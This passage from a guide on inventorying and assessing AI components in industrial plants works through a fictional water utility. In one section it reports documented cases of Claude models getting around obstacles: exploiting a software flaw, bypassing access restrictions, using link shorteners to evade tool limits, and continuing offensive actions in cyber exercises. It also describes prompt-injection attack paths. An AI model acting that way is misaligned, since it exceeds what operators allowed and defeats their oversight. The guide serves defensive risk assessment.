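A language model produces likely text, which can be false. This failure can occur without an attacker when the model can't answer a question from its training or the retrieved documents, and a person or program uses its answer without checking. For example, an engineer may ask for the torque setting of a bolt that the manual doesn't mention and receive a precise but unsupported number.

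Models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many topics in a test called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" looks only at the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates in November of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates in late October of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

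A rate of 59% means that a model gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers were false. At that rate, a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly would give wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40 and decline to answer 16. A model can answer many questions correctly and still often give a wrong answer instead of declining. GPT-6.2 Astra gave more correct answers than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis. Comparisons with rates from before October are unreliable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected others.

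The questions test general knowledge, not knowledge of one plant's pumps, and the maintenance assistant has manuals to consult, so the figures can't predict how often it will invent a torque setting. They can help an operator choose between two otherwise similar models. They also suggest improving the weekly check by including, among the thirty or so questions staff ask the assistant, several that its documents don't answer. The correct response to those is to say that the documents don't contain the answer.

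Invented content in PLC code can last longer than a bad answer in a chat. If the model makes up a function name, the engineering software will usually reject the program before it can do harm, but a wrong limit or a reversed condition can pass that check and stay in the controller. There is little evidence about the physical effects of such errors. Zhou and colleagues compared earlier work, including LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC, two systems that use language models to write PLC programs, and judged that neither had confirmed physical results as its main aim or measured them fully. Operators who load generated code therefore have to rely on their own tests, which should cover unusual cases and preferably run on a spare controller.

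### Drift

An assistant can drift even if its model version is fixed. For example, engineers may rename a valve or adopt a new abbreviation in their work orders while the assistant still uses the old documents. Its answers then become slightly less reliable, but too gradually for anyone to notice from one day to the next.

CISA and its partners advise operators to compare a system's false alarms with how often the real event happens. Suppose a predictive model checks 200 pumps once a week for five weeks, and five of those 1,000 checks come just before a real failure. If the model raises a false alarm in 2% of the other checks, staff get about 20 false alarms and at most five real ones. If drift raises the false-alarm rate to 4%, they get about 40 false alarms and may well start to ignore every alarm, including a real one, in which case the failure it warned of can harm the process.

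The agencies recommend setting thresholds in advance for returning to a system without AI. For the maintenance assistant, the threshold might be three wrong answers in the weekly check. Such a number is easier to agree on before the engineers come to depend on the tool.

### Loss of service

A hosted model can stop working because the internet connection fails, the provider withdraws the model, or usage reaches a limit. An attacker can also stop it by flooding the service with requests. The harm depends on the fallback, which matters most where a pumping schedule waits for the model's output.

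A language-model component can fail by answering too late. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents propose corrections after a fault in an industrial process and a simulation tests each proposal. If the agents don't find a safe plan within a set time, they hand control to the safety system. An operator that lets a model propose actions needs a similar time limit, which should be based on the process. If a tank takes two hours to empty, for example, the limit should be less than two hours.

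Partial failures are harder to spot. For example, the nightly transfer to the historian copy may fail while the assistant keeps answering fluently from the previous day's data. Showing the time of the latest measurement next to each answer is an easy way to expose this.

### Unintended action without an attacker

An agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it. The best recent documentation is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, which describes what the company's Claude models did during tests and everyday work. The cases fall into four groups:

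- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- Claude used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all of its internal evaluations. No outsider had manipulated Claude in these cases. When something blocked the direct way to do its task, it had enough access to take another route.

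These events happened on websites and in office-type software, not in a plant, and an operator can't calculate a failure rate from examples like these. But the conditions behind them are common in plants. Suppose the water company asks an agent to update pump records, but the agent's account can't edit them. If the shared drive contains a file with an engineer's password, the agent may use it. The records would then be up to date, but the log would show the engineer's name. Several of Anthropic's cases involved getting around a restriction, so assessors shouldn't count a rule in the agent's instructions as a barrier.

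A separate Anthropic investigation examined cybersecurity exercises in which Claude had attacked real systems. Anthropic later edited the record of one case to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out an attack, and notes that in some cases the models tried to stop the task. Still, operators who test agents before using them can't rely on an agent to notice that a "test" controller actually runs the pumps. Staff have to confirm before the test that no route leads from the test system to the plant.

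### How MITRE ATLAS and ATT&CK for ICS fit together

MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, maintains public catalogues of attackers' methods. ATT&CK for Enterprise covers attacks on office networks, ATT&CK for ICS covers attacks on control systems, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. All three describe attacks in terms of tactics (the attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (ways of achieving those aims).

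CISA and its partners advise teams that use ATT&CK for Enterprise to add ATLAS when they model threats. A plant should also add ATT&CK for ICS, because an attack that reaches a pump extends beyond the office network. Assessors write out each attack path step by step and look for the technique that matches each step. In an attack through the maintenance assistant, ATLAS covers the planting of text in a manual. If the attacker then uses the assistant's account to log in to another server, ATT&CK for Enterprise covers that step, and ATT&CK for ICS covers a command that changes the level at which the pump starts. The catalogues also include ways to detect or prevent many techniques, so the team doesn't have to invent its own.

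The catalogues describe what attackers do, so they are little help with invented answers, drift or an agent that exceeds its task. The table shows where each threat appears in the inventory and which catalogue to consult.

| Threat | Inventory fields to check | Entry that should cause concern | MITRE catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Data and retrieval sources | Outsiders can add text that the model reads | ATLAS |
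| Corrupted retrieval data | Data and retrieval sources | Nobody checks new documents or removes old ones | ATLAS, if deliberate |
| Misuse of tools and accounts | Tools and write permissions; accounts and credentials | The account can change more than the task requires | ATLAS, then ATT&CK for Enterprise or ICS |
| Compromised model or supplier | AI model, version and host; AI bill of materials | Unknown origin, or a version that can change without notice | ATLAS and ATT&CK |
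| Leakage of plant data | Data flows; host | The supplier may keep the data or train on it | ATLAS and ATT&CK |
| Invented answers | Who acts on the output | No time to check, or nothing to check against | None |
| Drift | AI model, version and host; last review | No tests since the last change to the plant or model | None |
| Loss of service | Fallback; dependent systems | Nobody has tried the fallback | ATT&CK, if deliberate |
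| Unintended action | Tools and write permissions | Only the instructions forbid an action | None |

The catalogues also leave a gap in the middle of many attack paths. In one possible path, planted text leads the assistant to recommend taking a pump out of service, and a planner agrees. ATLAS covers the planted text, and ATT&CK for ICS includes outcomes such as loss of control and damage to property. Assessors cannot determine from either catalogue whether this planner would believe the recommendation, or whether the tank would run dry before anyone noticed. Even a direct command may have no lasting effect. In *PLCBench*, 62 of the 137 runs that changed a relevant value did not reach the harmful state, in some cases because the control program or a protective trip pushed the process back.

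*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should judge the action a model proposes separately from its diagnosis. A model may correctly identify a loss of cooling in a chemical reactor and then recommend an action that breaks a procedure, relies on a faulty flow meter or comes too late. The framework first checks that the proposal is complete and properly recorded. It then checks the evidence, the model's understanding of the hazard, whether the system has the authority to propose the action, and the likely physical result. Failing any one check disqualifies the proposal, however well it does on the others. If the evidence is poor, a recommendation to wait, verify a reading or call a supervisor can pass.

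So far the framework covers only a chemical reactor and a distillation column, and Misra and colleagues don't claim that it works across industry or that a passing system is ready for use. Assessors can still use its questions on paper by asking, for each harmful output on their list, what evidence the person would see, whether procedure allows the action, how long the process would take to reach a dangerous state, and what would stop it before then. An operator or process engineer usually has to answer these questions because the answers depend on plant details, such as tank volume, that attack catalogues don't include.

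### Language models in safety decisions

Some of the firmest advice in the joint guidance from CISA and its partners is against using LLMs to make safety decisions. The agencies cite reliability, since a false answer could lead to unsafe operation, damaged equipment or a halt in production. They add that AI systems may not meet the strict standards for safety certification, and that it is still unclear whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for OT. They also state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety.

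The agencies' advice is sound until someone can show in advance where a new model will fail. The strongest objection is that the advice is a year old and models have improved a great deal since. A model that guesses on 4% of the questions it can't answer is clearly a better adviser than one that guesses on 59%. But a safety function has to work in the worst conditions, possibly during an attack, and an average over general questions is little evidence that a model will do so. In the control-room simulation, models with similar overall results also failed in different situations, which makes it hard to know in advance where a new one will fail.

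Assessors should apply it to more than emergency shutdowns. A tool that ranks alarms in a summary influences which danger the shift deals with first. The water company can keep the summary for planning the day's work, but operators should continue to respond to the original alarm list.

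## A worked example at a water utility

The fictional water company serves 120,000 people from one treatment plant, with eleven pumping stations and six storage tanks, and has found five AI components. Two of them, B and C, are both part of the maintenance assistant. The scores are illustrative judgements, and another team could reasonably choose different ones.

The assessment team keeps the four unacceptable outcomes already named (a day without water for the town, a chlorine overdose, a burst main and a pump that starts during repairs). It adds a fifth, any district going without water for more than six hours.

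The historian matters more here than at many plants because a conventional scheduling program reads flows and tank levels from it each evening to plan the next day's pumping. An operator approves the schedule and the SCADA system carries it out. The program contains no trained model, so it stays in the ordinary OT inventory.

### Five short inventory records

| | Component | Runs on | Reads | Can change | Who acts on the output |
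|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Predictive maintenance model | Server on the business network | Pump vibration and temperature, by logging in to the historian | Nothing | Maintenance planner, within days |
| B | LLM that answers operators' questions | Server at the plant | Manuals and alarm logs | Nothing | Operators, within minutes |
| C | Agent that drafts work orders | Supplier's cloud | Historian, past work orders, contractors' inspection reports | Draft work orders; values in the historian | Maintenance planner, the same day |
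| D | Assistant that writes PLC code | Engineering workstation, with a model in the supplier's cloud | PLC programs that the engineer opens | Program files on the workstation | Controls engineer, who loads the code into the PLCs |
| E | Cloud assistant that summarizes alarms | SCADA server and the vendor's cloud | Alarm history; anything else is unknown | Unknown | Operators, within minutes |

The team found A, B and C through purchase records, and an engineer mentioned D in an interview. Nobody at the company knew about E until the firewall log showed the SCADA server contacting a new address every five minutes. The vendor had switched the assistant on in a software update a month earlier.

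CISA drew up example lists with water organizations for the OT inventory guide. Chemical dosing systems are high-criticality in these lists, instruments that measure chlorine are medium, and operators' workstations are low. CISA didn't visit any sites to make the lists and doesn't present them as authoritative, but they are a reasonable start. Although D runs on a workstation, the team rates it as high because the engineer can load its code into the PLC that doses chlorine.

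### The full record for the work-order agent

| Field | Entry for C |
|---|---|
| Name and purpose | Work-order agent; drafts repair orders from sensor readings and inspection reports |
| Owner | Maintenance manager |
| AI model, version and host | Supplier's general model, version not fixed, in the supplier's cloud |
| System instructions | On the supplier's administration page; the supplier and the maintenance manager can edit them |
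| Data and retrieval sources | Historian; past work orders; inspection reports, which four contractors can upload |
| Tools and write permissions | Creates draft orders. Sends database commands to the historian, **where its account can add and overwrite values** |
| Accounts and credentials | Own account in the work-order system, for drafts only. In the historian, **it shares the laboratory software's account**. The supplier's cloud stores both passwords |
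| Data flows | Historian to C, and C to historian; inspection reports to C; work-order system to C and back |
| Who acts on the output | Planner approves each draft, usually within a few minutes, and can check live readings. Nobody approves changes to the historian |
| Dependent systems | Work-order system, then pumps; historian, then A and the scheduling program, then pumps |
| Criticality | High, because of the scheduling program |
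| Fallback | Planner writes the orders; last tried in March 2026 |
| Last review | 12 November 2026, historian administrator |
| Supplier's AI bill of materials | Requested, not yet received |

C only needs to read from the historian, and the supplier's manual describes the connection as read-only. C has had write access since the installation, when the integrator wanted an account that already worked through the firewall and gave C the one the laboratory software uses to enter water-quality results. The historian's administrator discovered this when she listed every account with write permission and saw two programs logging in with the laboratory's account. C's tool passes on any command the model writes, so only the account's permissions limit what those commands can do.

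WHO's *Water safety plan manual* (2023) describes a similar discovery in Australia. While inspecting a treatment plant to check a draft diagram, staff found an old valve that was not on the diagram. If it had leaked or someone had opened it, untreated water could have bypassed the plant and entered the town's pipes. Likewise, the water company's staff would not have learned about the shared account by reading C's manual.

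### Scoring likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5

Semi-quantitative scoring uses numbers to represent levels of likelihood and consequence. The numbers have no fixed meaning outside the assessment. According to NIST's *Special Publication 800-30*, a guide to risk assessment, assessors therefore need to define each level clearly or give examples of it, and to state the time period each likelihood covers.

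The team measures consequences in person-days, so that 1,000 people without safe water for half a day count as 500.

| Score | Likelihood within 12 months | Person-days without safe water |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1% | Below 100 |
| 2 | 1% to 5% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 5% to 20% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 20% to 50% | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 5 | Above 50% | Above 100,000, or a likely death |

Water utilities often know this kind of scoring already, because WHO uses it for risks to drinking water. WHO also recommends describing each event in the form "X happens because of Y". An entry such as "dirty pipes" is too vague, and so is "AI failure", because the team can't tell from either one what caused the problem or how to prevent it.

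The team has to estimate the probabilities itself because published tests of language models in simulated plants don't provide them for a waterworks. The team considers both the chance that an event starts and the chance that it then causes harm, as NIST describes. For C, it estimates a 40% chance of a harmful change to the historian within a year and a 25% chance that such a change leaves the tanks short of water. Multiplying these gives 10%, which scores 3.

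| | Event | Likelihood | Consequence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 people lose water for a day because the model misses a worn bearing and the standby pump fails to start | 2 (about 3%) | 2 (500 person-days) | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| B | 8,000 people lose water for half a day because the LLM quotes the wrong manual and an operator closes the wrong valve | 3 (about 10%) | 3 (4,000) | 3 × 3 = 9 |
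| C | 30,000 people lose water for a day because the agent overwrites flow readings and the scheduling program plans too little pumping | 3 (about 10%) | 4 (30,000) | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| D | 120,000 people can't drink the water for two days because generated code contains a wrong chlorine limit | 2 (about 3%) | 5 (240,000) | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| E | 8,000 people lose water for half a day because the assistant's summary leaves out a low-tank alarm | 4 (about 30%) | 3 (4,000) | 4 × 3 = 12 |

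WHO advises teams to check that existing safeguards work before they score a risk. In C's case, the PLC would still raise a low-tank alarm, whatever the historian contained. But on a hot evening the two districts use water faster than the pumps can deliver it, so an alarm from a half-empty tank would come too late.

The check on D found a bigger problem. WHO counts monitoring as a safeguard only if it triggers an automatic correction. The plant seems to meet this condition, because an instrument measures the chlorine and stops the dosing pump if there is too much. But the stop command is in the same PLC program that the engineer edits with D's help, so one bad change could both raise the dose and disable the stop.

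If the team had missed C's write access, the worst event it listed for C would have been a planner approving a wrong draft and taking a healthy pump out of service. About 500 people on high ground would lose water for a day, which gives a consequence score of 2. The likelihood score would still be 3, since planners approve most drafts quickly. C would have scored 3 × 2 = 6 and ranked fourth, behind B, instead of sharing first place with E.

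E's likelihood is the least reliable number in the table. The team chose 4 mainly because the vendor hasn't said how the assistant selects alarms, and the true likelihood might be as low as 2. NIST suggests giving a range in such cases, so E's score would be 6 to 12. Readers could then see that the vendor's answer could halve the score, whereas a score of 12 alone makes E look as well understood as C.

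### How one point changes the order

D is third, behind C and E. Suppose one engineer thinks its likelihood should be 3, because the company has only one spare controller for testing code. D's score rises from 10 to 3 × 5 = 15, which moves it to first. The engineer may have changed the estimate only from 3% to 6%, and nobody on the team can tell those two apart. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) lists 24 problems with such methods, including that a slight change in an estimate near a boundary can greatly change the result.

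The multiplication itself has no mathematical basis, because the scores from 1 to 5 are ordinal. They rank things but don't measure the distance between them. By the team's own definitions, a consequence of 4 is about a hundred times as bad as a consequence of 2, not twice as bad. As Krisper points out, nobody would multiply the words "high" and "moderate", but the same operation looks reasonable once numbers replace the words. The choice to multiply is also arbitrary. If the team had added the two scores instead, C, D and E would have tied at 7.

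The best-known criticism is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. A risk matrix is a table that assigns a priority to each combination of likelihood and consequence, and multiplying the two scores is one way to fill it in. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%. They can give the same rating to risks of very different size, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

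Krisper repeats one of Cox's examples, which uses a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. The standard classes both leaks as frequent, and rates the first as medium because each leak is negligible and the second as high. But the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

The water company's scores have the same fault. The next table multiplies the team's estimated percentages by its estimated person-days to give the expected loss per year.

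| | Score | Expected loss in person-days |
|---|---|---|
| D | 10 | 3% × 240,000 = 7,200 |
| C | 12 | 10% × 30,000 = 3,000 |
| E | 12 | 30% × 4,000 = 1,200 |
| B | 9 | 10% × 4,000 = 400 |
| A | 4 | 3% × 500 = 15 |

D's expected loss is six times E's, although D has the lower score. B scores only one point less than D, but its expected loss is one eighteenth as large. Multiplying the scores distorts the comparison because it treats a step on either scale as equal. One step up the consequence scale means about ten times as much harm, while one step up the likelihood scale raises the chance by a much smaller factor. The percentages are guesses too, so the new column is no more certain than the scores, but its arithmetic is valid.

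Cox found that matrices perform worst when more severe events are rarer, and that they can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. The top three components fit this pattern. From E to C to D, the likelihood falls from 4 to 3 to 2 while the consequence rises from 3 to 4 to 5. Industrial risks often fit it too, because companies have worked to make their worst accidents rare.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested a matrix on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data. Rarer infections tended to be more severe, as Cox's argument requires. Some infections that the matrix rated as low risk were a thousand times riskier than others with the same rating. But the matrix ranked no pair in the real data in the wrong order, and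 the researchers had to generate extra data points to produce such a pair. They conclude that organizations should keep using matrices to "inform, but not drive" decisions. They chose blood because data on drinking water are hard to translate into health risks, which is another reason for a water company to be cautious about its numbers.

The score table, then, is mainly useful for making the team write down its reasons, and it would be a mistake to read it as a list of priorities. With the reasons written down, the engineer who disagrees about D can point to the spare controller and not just to a number.

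### Ranking by consequence first

A simple alternative is to sort the components by consequence and use likelihood only to separate those at the same level. D comes first with a consequence of 5, followed by C with 4. B and E both have 3, and E goes ahead because its likelihood is higher. A is last. Raising D's likelihood by a point no longer changes the order, and neither would the choice between adding and multiplying the two scores.

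This approach suits the company's evidence. Engineers can work out fairly well how many people a tank supplies and how long it takes to refill, but they have little basis for estimating how often someone will attack it. An attacker can also respond to the company's defences. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008), a paper about terrorism, argues that assigning probabilities to an intelligent opponent's actions can produce mistaken estimates. Cox prefers models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one. The team can do this informally. If it closes C's route to the historian, for example, it should ask which other account an attacker would try.

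Ranking by consequence also has a serious weakness. With the leaking machines, it would put the ten-pound leak first, just as the military standard wrongly does. A company that ranks strictly this way may spend its whole budget on a barely possible disaster while a small fault cuts off a few streets every week. The team therefore drops any event if it can't describe a believable path to it, and leaves frequent minor faults to the maintenance budget. NIST also warns that an assessment's starting point can bias the results, and suggests a second pass from a different one, such as known weaknesses.

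Krisper would abandon ordinal scores. He recommends estimating a range for each quantity, simulating many possible years and comparing the losses with what the organization is willing to accept. This makes sense for a company with good failure data and someone who can build the model. NIST notes that the expert time and tools needed for quantitative methods can outweigh the benefits. That is probably the case here, with five components and almost no data on AI incidents.

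A ranking of components isn't enough to decide which work to do first. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, showed that working down a priority list can fail to select the best set of measures when the amounts by which they reduce risk are uncertain but correlated. A ranking also leaves out how much work each measure takes and what else it protects. Removing C's write access takes an hour or two. It also protects A and the scheduling program, which read the same data, so the company should do it straight away even though D ranks higher.

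### The one-page handover

The people who will design the zones and permissions may not have attended the assessment, and they don't need its full record. WHO warns that overlong descriptions of a water system can hide the information that matters, and recommends tables and diagrams. The team writes them one page, with links to the inventory for the protocols and network addresses that CISA and its partners say designers need to define conduits. Because the page lists the plant's weak points, it needs the same protection as the inventory.

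Entries A and C both use pump readings, so one export can serve both. In the joint guidance, CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the OT network pushes data out and nothing outside has a standing connection into it. They recommend one-way transfer and an audited staging buffer, an intermediate store where staff can log what passes through. For AI that updates control logic, they recommend points where a person must intervene. The team applies this to D by requiring a second engineer for changes to chlorine dosing.

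C needs a replacement for the shared account before anyone changes its password, or the laboratory won't be able to enter its results. E has no required flows because nobody at the company asked for it. If operators later want alarm summaries, the company can treat E as a new purchase.

The page that the team hands over reads as follows.

The utility aims to prevent five outcomes: a chlorine overdose, a town without water for a day, a district without water for more than six hours, a burst supply pipe, and a pump starting during repairs.

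**Order of work:** D, C, E, B, A. Do two quick jobs first: remove C's access to the historian and switch E off.

**All components in use:** send a log of inputs, outputs and actions to the log server, under a separate identity for each component.

| | Required flows | Flows to remove | Permissions | Open questions, with owner and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Historian to staging buffer, one way; buffer to A; A to planner | A's login to the historian | Read pump data in the buffer | Does A need data more than once an hour? Maintenance manager, 4 weeks |
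| B | Alarm log to B; approved manuals to B; B to operators' screens | B's server to the internet; contractors' uploads to the manuals folder | Read alarm log and approved manuals; no SCADA account | Can each answer show the manual and pumping station it refers to? Operations manager, 4 weeks |
| C | Buffer to C; past orders and checked inspection reports to C; C to work-order system | Every connection between C and the historian | Own account; read pump data, orders and reports; create drafts, but not issue orders | Has C already changed any readings? Historian administrator, 3 days |
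| D | Code between D and the supplier's cloud, from a separate office computer; tested code to the workstation; workstation to PLCs while an engineer loads it | Workstation to the internet | D edits files in one folder and has no PLC access; two engineers approve dosing changes | Can the chlorine stop work without the dosing PLC? Controls engineer, 2 weeks |
| E | None | SCADA server to the vendor's cloud | None; disable the vendor's account for E | What data did the vendor keep? Will the next update switch E on again? SCADA administrator, 1 week |

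## Checking that both steps are complete and meeting legal requirements

A manager who didn't attend the water company's assessment can't tell from the one-page handover whether the team missed a sixth component or filled in the tables with guesses. The tests below help check for both, and someone outside the team should run them.

### Estimating how many components the search missed

No search can prove that it found everything, but the overlap between the results of two independent searches gives a rough idea of how much both missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

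Suppose a larger utility finds 12 AI components in its network logs and 10 through interviews and purchase records. Six are on both lists, so the utility knows of 12 + 10 − 6 = 16. The logs included 6 of the 10 components on the other list, or 60%. If they also included 60% of all the utility's AI components, then 12 is 60% of the total. The total is then 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, so about four are still missing.

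With numbers this small, the estimate is very rough. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the true total could be from the 16 known components to about 25. Staff also have to match the lists carefully. If they don't realize that a "pump advisor" on an invoice is the tool behind an unfamiliar cloud address in the logs, the overlap falls from 6 to 5 and the estimate rises to 24.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the two searches are independent, so that a component on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Both searches tend to find the same easy cases. For example, a chatbot subscription that fifty engineers use every day will show up in invoices, interviews and logs. Such cases make the estimate too low by increasing the overlap. With 8 matches instead of 6, the utility would know of 14 components and estimate a total of 15, so it might think it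 had missed only one.

Some components can't appear on either list, such as a model that came free with a pump controller and never connects to its vendor. If the utility had ten of these in addition to the estimated 20, the true total would be 30, but the formula would still give 20.

The estimate can also be too high, for example if the purchase records list mostly paid tools and the logs mostly free ones, so that few entries match. The utility then does some extra searching. An estimate that is too low may lead it to stop early, so the manager should never treat the estimate as proof that the search is finished.

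The two lists aren't independent if staff search the logs for names from the paperwork. For the estimate, someone who hasn't seen the results from the paperwork should go through at least a month of logs.

The manager can then try a different method on a small part of the plant, such as inspecting two pumping stations and asking the vendor of every controller there about built-in AI. If this reveals a component on neither list, the utility should extend the search to the other stations. The water company should go straight to the inspection because it has too few components for the formula to be useful. With two lists of three components each, for example, one match gives an estimate of nine and two matches give 4.5.

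### Comparing the records with the live system

An inventory can include every component and still be wrong about what they can do, as the water company's would have been if staff had relied on the manual for agent C. A checker should therefore look at the system itself:

- The administration page shows which model version is running.
- The receiving system's list of accounts shows what each one can read and change.
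- A day of firewall logs shows where data actually goes.
- The person who acts on the output can describe the last time they rejected it, and what they compared it with.

Looking up an account's permissions is enough. Nobody should test write access by writing to a live historian or controller.

The checker should also pick an account or outside connection from the live system and look for its record, because starting from the records reveals wrong entries but not missing ones.

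A small sample can be falsely reassuring. If 9 of 40 records are wrong, a random sample of ten will miss all nine about one time in twenty. It is safer to check the records of all components that have a path to the process and sample only the rest.

### Testing the threat assessment

For every component with a path to the process, the auditor should be able to find a consequence, an owner and a decision. The consequence should be a physical event of a stated size, such as "8,000 people lose water for half a day". "Operational disruption" is too vague. The owner should know that they own the component, which the auditor can check with a phone call. The decision should be to accept the risk, reduce it or remove the component, and the record should show the date and the name of the manager who decided. "Monitor the situation" counts as a decision only if it includes what staff are looking for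 and what they will do if they see it.

An assessment can pass with open questions, such as the water company's question about the chlorine stop, as long as each question has an owner, a deadline and an interim precaution.

It is easy to fill in a table without understanding the plant, so the auditor should also ask an engineer from outside the team to trace one scenario from input to physical effect. The auditor should choose the scenario, since the team would probably offer its best-documented one. For agent C, the trace and the evidence for each step might be:

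1. A contractor uploads an inspection report with a wrong flow reading. The list of people who can upload reports confirms that this is possible.
2. C reads the report and writes a command to "correct" the historian. A test with a copy of the historian shows whether C does this.
3. The historian accepts the command. The account list shows that the laboratory's account can overwrite values.
4. The scheduling program plans too little pumping. Engineers can run the program on altered data to confirm it.
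5. An operator approves the schedule, and the SCADA system carries it out. Past approvals show how often operators change a schedule.
6. On a hot evening, two districts use water faster than the pumps can deliver it, and their tanks run dry. Tank volumes and past demand show how long this takes.

The team fails the test if any step amounts to "the AI causes a fault". If the engineer finds that a step can't happen, for instance because the scheduling program rejects implausible readings, the team has overestimated the risk. Once the company removes C's access to the historian, step 3 no longer works for C. The engineer should then look for another way to reach step 4, such as an attack on the laboratory software, which still has write access.

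The auditor should also pick one component that received only a short screening and ask which independent safeguard justified the shorter review. If that safeguard is an alarm that uses the same data as the component, the component needs a full analysis.

### Events that reopen either step

The plant's change process handles routine updates to the inventory. Some events require staff to repeat part of the search or the assessment.

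| Event | What to do with the inventory | What to do with the threat assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Someone discovers an unlisted component | Find out which search should have found it, and repeat that search | Assess the component |
| A component gets a new tool, account or write permission, or a source that outsiders can edit | Update the record and check it against the live system | Reassess its paths to the process |
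| The supplier replaces the model, or another company buys the supplier | Check the version, host and data terms | Repeat the tests and review what a hostile supplier could do |
| The plant gets a new tank, chemical or major customer | Check the links to dependent systems | Review the list of unacceptable outcomes |
| Fewer people check the output, or they have less time | Update the entry on who acts on it | Review every path that counts those people as a safeguard |
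| A safeguard or fallback fails a test | Record the result and date | Reassess every path that relies on it |
| A government agency warns of a new kind of attack | Look for the affected products | Review the routes and likelihoods |
| An incident or near miss occurs at this plant or a similar one | Compare the record with what happened | Check whether the team had identified the path |
| A year passes | Repeat the estimate and the spot check | Trace a new scenario |

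Most of these events affect only a few entries. For example, Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reported on 3 December that CISA had issued new defensive guidance in response to AI-driven attacks on government agencies and critical infrastructure. The water company should check whether any of its safeguards depend on staff noticing an intruder within hours, because an automated attack may take minutes. It doesn't need to recalculate how many people each tank supplies.

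### Legal duties in December 2026

Few laws require an AI inventory by name, but several require operators to list or assess systems that may include AI. Most guidance on AI in infrastructure is voluntary, especially in the United States. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), says that few guardrails have emerged to ensure that operators understand and manage AI's most acute risks. It calls on operators and governments to act now, before AI is so deeply embedded that changing course becomes too difficult and expensive.

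| Rule | Who has to comply | Most relevant duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP-002 | Owners and operators of the North American high-voltage grid | Identify cyber systems and categorize them by their effect on the grid | In force |
| America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 | US community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people | Assess risks, including those to computer and automated systems, every five years | In force |
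| NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organizations in critical sectors in the EU | Analyse risks and manage assets | In force through national laws |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Suppliers and users of certain AI safety components | Manage risks, keep logs and provide human oversight | Applies from 2 December 2027 |

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for the power grid. One of these, CIP-002, covers a device if its failure or misuse could affect the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. Utilities must ignore any backup equipment when assessing this. They then rate their systems as high, medium or low impact, review the result at least every 15 months and have a senior manager approve it. NERC revises its standards, so utilities need to check which version applies to them.

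The 15-minute test would probably include an AI agent that can open circuit breakers, but exclude a maintenance model whose advice a planner considers for several days. The standard also requires a list of the sites that contain low-impact systems, but not of the systems themselves. A utility can therefore comply fully and still have no record of a language model at a small substation.

Utilities that want to use a cloud-hosted model also have to work out for themselves how it fits the mandatory rules. The US Department of Energy published a cloud security profile for the energy sector on 1 December 2026, but it is voluntary and mentions NERC's cybersecurity standards only once, according to Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026).

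If the water company were in the United States, its size would have required it to certify a risk assessment by 31 March 2025 and another five years later. A language model it installed in 2026 might not appear in a mandatory assessment until 2030, which is far too late for software that can change every month.

**NIS2** is an EU directive that covers energy, transport, drinking water, wastewater and other sectors. Its minimum security measures include risk analysis and asset management, and an organization's management has to approve and oversee the measures. For the most important organizations, national laws have to allow maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

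The directive doesn't prescribe inventory fields or mention AI inventories. But an AI component that a water company uses to run its service is part of its information systems, so leaving it out of the inventory would be hard to justify. A separate, more detailed EU regulation requires cloud providers and some other digital companies to keep inventories that are complete, accurate, up to date and consistent. Water and power companies don't have to follow it, but those four criteria are a good standard for auditors to use.

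The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. The original text gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example, and excludes components used only for cybersecurity. Suppliers of high-risk systems have the most duties. Organizations that use these systems must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the systems, and keep the logs for at least six months.

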